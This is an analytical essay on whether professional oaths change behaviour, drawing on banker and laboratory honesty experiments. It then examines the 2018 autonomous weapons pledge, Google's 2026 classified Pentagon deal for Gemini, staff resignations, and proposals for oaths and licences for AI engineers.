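Weitzel and Kirchler concluded that the oath is more than a reminder to think of the customer. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The three percentages represent 31, 20 and 24 visits, so the results for the two questions differ by only four visits. The experiment was large enough to detect the big effect that Dutch policy experts had predicted for the question about clients' interests, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

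The advice also improved less than the headline figure suggests. Advice that favoured neither option rose from 4.5% of visits to 17.9% after the question about the oath, while the average balance of advice between loan and savings hardly changed. Many customers would have avoided being steered towards the loan without being told to use their savings.

It is also unclear why the question worked. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals for the most likely explanation, and 30% chose the risk of a complaint. About 25% chose a sense of moral obligation, 22% a reminder to act in the customer's interest, and 20% the impression that the customer understood finance. If fear of a complaint explains much of the effect, an oath with no disciplinary body behind it would work less well.

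The most important limit is that every adviser in the experiment had already sworn the oath. Weitzel and Kirchler measured the effect of a reminder, so their results can't show whether advisers who had never sworn would have behaved worse. The law applied to all bank staff, which left no comparable group of unsworn Dutch bankers. In the control visits, without a reminder, nearly half of advisers favoured the loan despite having sworn the oath.

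Rotblat also wanted universities to teach ethics. In a 2018 study, from which Weitzel and Kirchler adapted their car loan, Job Harms tested an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank and found no effect on the advice that customers received. A university course may work differently, but the result is not encouraging.

### Experiments that compare sworn and unsworn people

Unlike the Dutch study, laboratory and online experiments can assign oaths at random. In the largest, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion.

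The other eleven oaths had no significant effect, so the wording matters. But it is hard to draw a rule for drafting oaths from this result. Researchers had proposed and selected all 21 wordings, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. A scientists' oath that sounds impressive could easily be ineffective, and the only way to find out would be to test it.

Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, found much larger effects in a laboratory in Lyon, with 757 participants, mostly students. In their game, an adviser sees three cards, each of which has an even chance of showing a star. The adviser tells an investor how many stars there are, and the investor decides whether to invest. The computer then draws one of the three cards, and the investment succeeds if it has a star. Advisers earn far more if the investor invests,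 whether or not the investment succeeds, so they have a reason to exaggerate the number of stars.

Before they began, some advisers typed out an oath, swearing on their honour to behave honestly and always tell the truth. Investors knew about the oath in the public version but not in the private one. Everyone played 18 rounds with changing partners.

| | No oath | Private oath | Public oath |
|---|---|---|---|
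| Advisers who always told the truth | 9.2% | 39.7% | 74.0% |
| Untrue announcements, all advisers | 52.3% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Rate of detectable lies, among advisers who lied at least once | 27.8% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Rate of deniable lies, among advisers who lied at least once | 63.2% | 62.8% | 53.2% |

A false claim to have three stars is detectable, because a blank card proves that the adviser lied. Claiming two stars when holding one is deniable, because the adviser can blame a blank card on bad luck. Advisers who lied under oath told fewer detectable lies than unsworn liars did, but told deniable ones at about the same rate. This held even when the investor did not know about the oath, and even when the researchers could not link choices to names. Kingsuwankul and colleagues infer that these advisers wanted to avoid giving themselves clear proof that they had broken their word. Another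 possibility is that the oath made some of the boldest liars honest, so that those who still lied were a different mix of people from the unsworn liars.

If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, it counts against an oath about research, because scientists can often easily deny having broken one. A scientist who has promised not to do harmful work can usually describe such work as defensive or as basic research, and may half believe that description.

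Making the oath public nearly doubled the share of advisers who were always truthful. This gives some support to Rotblat's hope that students would take a pledge at graduation, and a reason to doubt that private signatures would work as well. However, the audience in Lyon was the person the adviser might deceive, whereas at a degree ceremony it would be classmates and parents.

The results also bear on the argument between supporters of oaths and supporters of codes. Every adviser had instructions to announce the true number of stars, but 90.8% of those who took no oath disobeyed at least once. A personal promise to be honest had a large effect where the rule alone had very little.

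An earlier experiment on a real code of conduct supports the same conclusion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Telling some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had no observable effect on their decisions. The problems were hypothetical and nobody promised to follow the code, so the experiment does not show whether an oath would have worked better.

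Oaths do not always help. Kingsuwankul and colleagues list dozens of earlier experiments. Most found some improvement, but in one, cheating in an exam doubled. The evidence on compulsory oaths is also mixed. Loonen and Rutgers cite research suggesting that people are more likely to keep a promise they made voluntarily, but in another of the listed experiments, on contributions to a common fund, the effect of a voluntary oath faded faster than that of a compulsory one.

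Dutch politicians wanted the banker's oath to restore public trust, but the Lyon results are discouraging. Kingsuwankul and colleagues told one group of investors about the oath and matched them with sworn advisers chosen because they lied about as often as unsworn ones. These investors' trust collapsed as they gained experience. Another group, who were not told about the oath, dealt with mostly honest advisers and came to trust them. In a separate survey, only 53.5% of residents of the Netherlands were certain or thought it likely that a bankers' oath existed.

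### What stands behind the doctors' oath

Doctors have much more than an oath to keep them in line. In Britain they need a licence from the General Medical Council, and a tribunal can suspend them or strike them off the register, whether or not they ever swore an oath. Patients also usually know who treated them and can complain or sue.

Doctors are subject to all of this at once, so their good conduct is weak evidence for the oath itself. Dutch bankers had a weaker version of the same arrangement, with temporary bans and a way for customers to complain, and it still dealt mainly with obvious misconduct. Most scientists have no licence to lose, and they resemble bank employees more than doctors, since many work in teams on projects chosen by an employer.

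### From one task to a career

The experiments are fairly good evidence that a well-worded promise can make people more honest in a task they are about to do. The participants in Lyon knew exactly how many stars they had, honesty cost them a few euros, and they finished within about 80 minutes. Even the bankers, who had sworn up to five years earlier, changed their advice when a customer had mentioned the oath a few minutes before.

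Rotblat wanted something much harder. Scientists would have to judge what their research might lead to, often with little information, and sometimes refuse work even if it meant losing their jobs. They would have to do this for forty years, usually without anyone reminding them of their promise. To test such an oath, researchers would have to randomly choose which graduates took it, then follow them long enough to see who turned down weapons work.

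## The 2018 autonomous weapons pledge and the oaths proposed for AI engineers

In 2018 many AI researchers, and some of the companies that employ them, publicly promised not to work on autonomous weapons. A military contract at Google tested that promise in 2026.

### What the signers promised

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the pledge. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, announced it on 18 July 2018 at a major AI conference in Stockholm. By then 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations had signed it, as Conn (2018) reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*.

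Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* agree that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. They promise to "neither participate in nor support" anyone's efforts to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. They object on moral grounds to machines making decisions for which other people, or nobody, would be culpable. They also argue that these weapons would make killing easier to carry out and harder to trace, and could set off an arms race.

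Conn defines autonomous weapons as those that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

The pledge resembles Rotblat's proposal, but neither it nor the announcement mentions him or an oath, and there is no sign that it came from him. It is closer to the Los Alamos Study Group's 2001 pledge. Both name the forbidden work, so a signer's good motives do not excuse doing it. But the 2018 pledge's word "support" is much vaguer than "participate", and most of the later argument about Google depends on what "support" means.

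Signers also call on governments to pass laws against the weapons, and say they are holding themselves to a high standard because such laws do not yet exist. Rotblat, by contrast, wanted scientists to restrain themselves partly so that governments would not impose rules that harmed science.

Rotblat's oath was for individuals, whereas the 2018 pledge is also open to organisations. Although a company can replace a scientist who refuses work, it can also refuse a contract on behalf of its whole staff. Most of the organisations that signed gave up nothing by doing so. Some, such as a student Amnesty group in Liverpool and the Sisters of St. Francis, were unlikely to build autonomous weapons anyway.

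Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had much more to give up by signing. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, and dozens of Google and DeepMind engineers. Google itself is not on the list of organisations that signed. The pledge has no penalty for breaking it, and nobody is assigned to check compliance.

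### Google drops its weapons exclusion

The pledge came when Google's employees had unusual influence. Earlier in 2018, about 4,000 of them had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Its refusal did not stop the work, just as Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had not stopped work on the atomic bomb. Palantir took over Maven, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

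In February 2025 Google revised its principles so that they no longer excluded weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

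That is hard to accept, because the 2018 principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, whatever the benefits. Much like the student pledge's promise to consider the ethics first, a promise to weigh benefits against harms rules out nothing in advance.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors, would not agree without explicit limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, though a federal judge later blocked enforcement of the label. Google's leaders could therefore see that refusing might lose the company money.

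Google did withdraw from one weapons project during this period, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It left on 11 February, although its submission had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that, according to internal records, the decision followed an ethics review. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective.

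### The Pentagon contract

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a deal for classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that refusing was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with harmful uses. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so Google cannot see what military users ask its models to do.

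The next day The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported wording, the military "should not" use Gemini for autonomous weapons, including target selection, or for domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract does not give Google "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* also reports.

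Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, which has its own classified agreement, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The clause on autonomous weapons is considerably weaker than the 2018 pledge. "Should not" is advice, which Google has no power to enforce. The clause also allows autonomous weapons that have "appropriate" human oversight, without defining the word. If an officer supervised a drone swarm without approving each attack, that might count as appropriate oversight, but the swarm would still be the kind of weapon the pledge's signers had renounced.

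A Google spokesperson defended the agreement, telling Reuters that giving the government access to the company's commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson added that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

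The employees' letter had none of the effect of the Maven petition. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that technology workers had lost much of their leverage over company policy.

### Turner's appeal to the signatories

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to prevent the company's Pentagon deal and left on 9 June 2026. In July he described the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* and, more briefly, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. These essays are the main source for what happened inside the company, and they give only one side of some private conversations.

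Turner concentrated on Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. He thought Google could cope with losing a hundred ordinary engineers, but that losing Dean would be a disaster. He also thought the pledge already committed Dean to leave if Google signed an unrestricted deal. Turner organised a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to stop any such deal.

In February, Dean had already publicly backed limits on autonomous weapons and shared a seven-year-old open letter, according to Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*. The letter was probably the 2018 pledge. At Turner's request, Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and Turner says he respects that. Over lunch in March, Turner proposed that Dean head a body to review military contracts. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation.

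Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding terms. The inference is weak because Google's leaders might have refused him anyway, especially after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff to evaluate. Some of their junior colleagues reviewed it, but Turner says the senior staff had not replied to him before Google signed.

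Outside Google, Turner approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the pledge and campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. By Turner's account, Russell agreed at a conference in February to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and promised a poll of its members, but neither appeared. Russell said publicly at the conference that a company's right to refuse to sell its product for a particular purpose should be protected. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent signatory, declined to make a statement.

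Even if this account is complete, Russell and Bengio kept the pledge. Signers promise not to take part in or support certain work, but they have no duty to speak out when other people do it. The student pledge also lacks this duty.

### Whether the signatories broke the pledge

Turner argues that the 2025 change and the 2026 contract both appear to violate the pledge. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and Google now supplies it to a military that wants autonomous weapons. Google has also signed away its ability to restrict how the military uses Gemini. In Turner's view, someone who stays and keeps improving the model is supporting the development of those weapons. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, The Next Web reports.

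In the signatories' defence, Turner does not allege that the Pentagon has put Gemini into an autonomous weapon. Google withdrew from the drone contest, which was much closer to the work the pledge forbids, and the company that made the contract never signed the pledge. "Support" could also be read broadly enough to include selling chips or office software to the Pentagon, which few signers can have meant to rule out.

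The last argument is weaker for Gemini than for office software. The contract mentions target selection, so both parties evidently foresaw that someone might use the model for it.

On this evidence, nobody has shown that Google DeepMind broke its promise not to participate. The claim that it kept its promise not to support the weapons is much harder to defend, because its parent company accepted terms that leave it unable to see or stop the use the laboratory had pledged not to support. Whether Dean and Hassabis personally kept the pledge depends largely on what they said in private. Secrecy also makes it very difficult to catch anyone breaking the pledge, and in the Lyon experiment, sworn advisers who lied told deniable lies about as often as unsworn ones.

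Turner says a signatory in this position can honestly do one of three things: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. That seems a fair minimum, since even a signatory who has kept the promise loses little by explaining how. Hassabis's interview doesn't meet that minimum, because he gave it before Google made the 2026 deal and was defending the 2025 principles.

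Hassabis objects to such commitments more generally. He told his biographer that it was unrealistic to fix bright lines years in advance, because people would probably draw them in the wrong places. He preferred to build trust within Google and have a say when safety issues came up. But the signers in 2018 drew their line in the right place, in that autonomous weapons were one of the main issues in dispute eight years later, although holding to it was difficult.

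In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, and Dean left to start a company that Google will invest in. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) links the changes to Google's struggle to keep up with competitors, so Dean's departure is not good evidence that he was keeping the pledge.

### The people who resigned

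Several other employees did leave in protest. René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, announced his resignation in June, saying management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October.

Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's contracts with both the Israeli and American militaries. The contracts troubled her because they could help kill people, whether or not a human made the final decision, so her objection was much broader than the pledge.

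Turner, who relied on the pledge more than anyone, wrote that he couldn't do any more work once Google had signed. He did not give a signature of his own as his reason for leaving. Rotblat likewise left Los Alamos without having sworn an oath. These cases suggest that some people will refuse military work even if they have made no pledge, but they are weak evidence about whether a pledge makes others more likely to refuse.

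Resigning also had personal consequences. Turner was unemployed when he wrote about his resignation, and Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. In the same BBC report, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes at length, Google said it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. A current employee told the BBC that many motivated people could leave, but that "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers could replace them.

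### Musk and the drone-swarm contest

Elon Musk signed the pledge in 2018. In February 2026, his company SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in the drone-swarm contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). xAI has also agreed to supply its models for classified military work.

Developing technology for drone swarms is closer to the work the pledge forbids than supplying a general-purpose model is, but it is still not a clear breach. The contest was for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for drones. The definition that the Future of Life Institute announced in 2018 covers a swarm if the drones choose their own targets after a general order, but not if a person orders every attack. Musk's companies could build the same control system for either purpose, which is a problem for any pledge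 that defines a weapon by how people use it.

### Oaths and licences for AI engineers

The 2018 pledge covers only autonomous weapons, which most people who build AI will never work on. Proposals aimed at AI engineers more generally include the "Hinton Oath", which appeared in TIME, and the Oxford Oath, a public draft from 2026.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asks for much more than a promise. She argues that AI systems cause harm largely because the engineers who build them either don't know how to make better ones or have employers who tell them not to. She doubts that governments have the speed and expertise to correct this, and notes that people who sue technology companies have had little success.

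Sharma would therefore require engineers to hold a licence before building commercial AI products. Engineers would work together on technical standards for each field that uses AI, and the profession would regulate itself. They would put their duty to the public before their employer's business interests, much as doctors put their duty to patients first.

Licensing differs from an oath mainly in the penalty for breaking the rules. An engineer who breaks an oath may lose some reputation, but one who loses a licence can no longer do the job. Licensing could also give engineers a protection that neither Rotblat's oath nor the 2018 pledge offers. If an engineer refused to build something that violated the profession's standards, the employer could not simply hire a more willing replacement, because every licensed engineer would have to follow the same standards.

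The Dutch banks' disciplinary body depended heavily on reports from employers, which is a reason for caution. A licensing body for AI engineers would need other ways to learn about bad work, such as its own inspections or reports from engineers with legal protection. It would also have to decide whom to blame for a system that hundreds of people built.

Licensing would probably have done little about Google's Pentagon contract. Sharma is mainly concerned with unsafe and poorly made commercial products, whereas Turner and his colleagues objected to what a customer might do with a product that worked. A licensing body could write a standard against autonomous weapons, but its power to exclude people from the profession would depend on the state. A government that wanted the weapons could exempt military work or overrule the standard.
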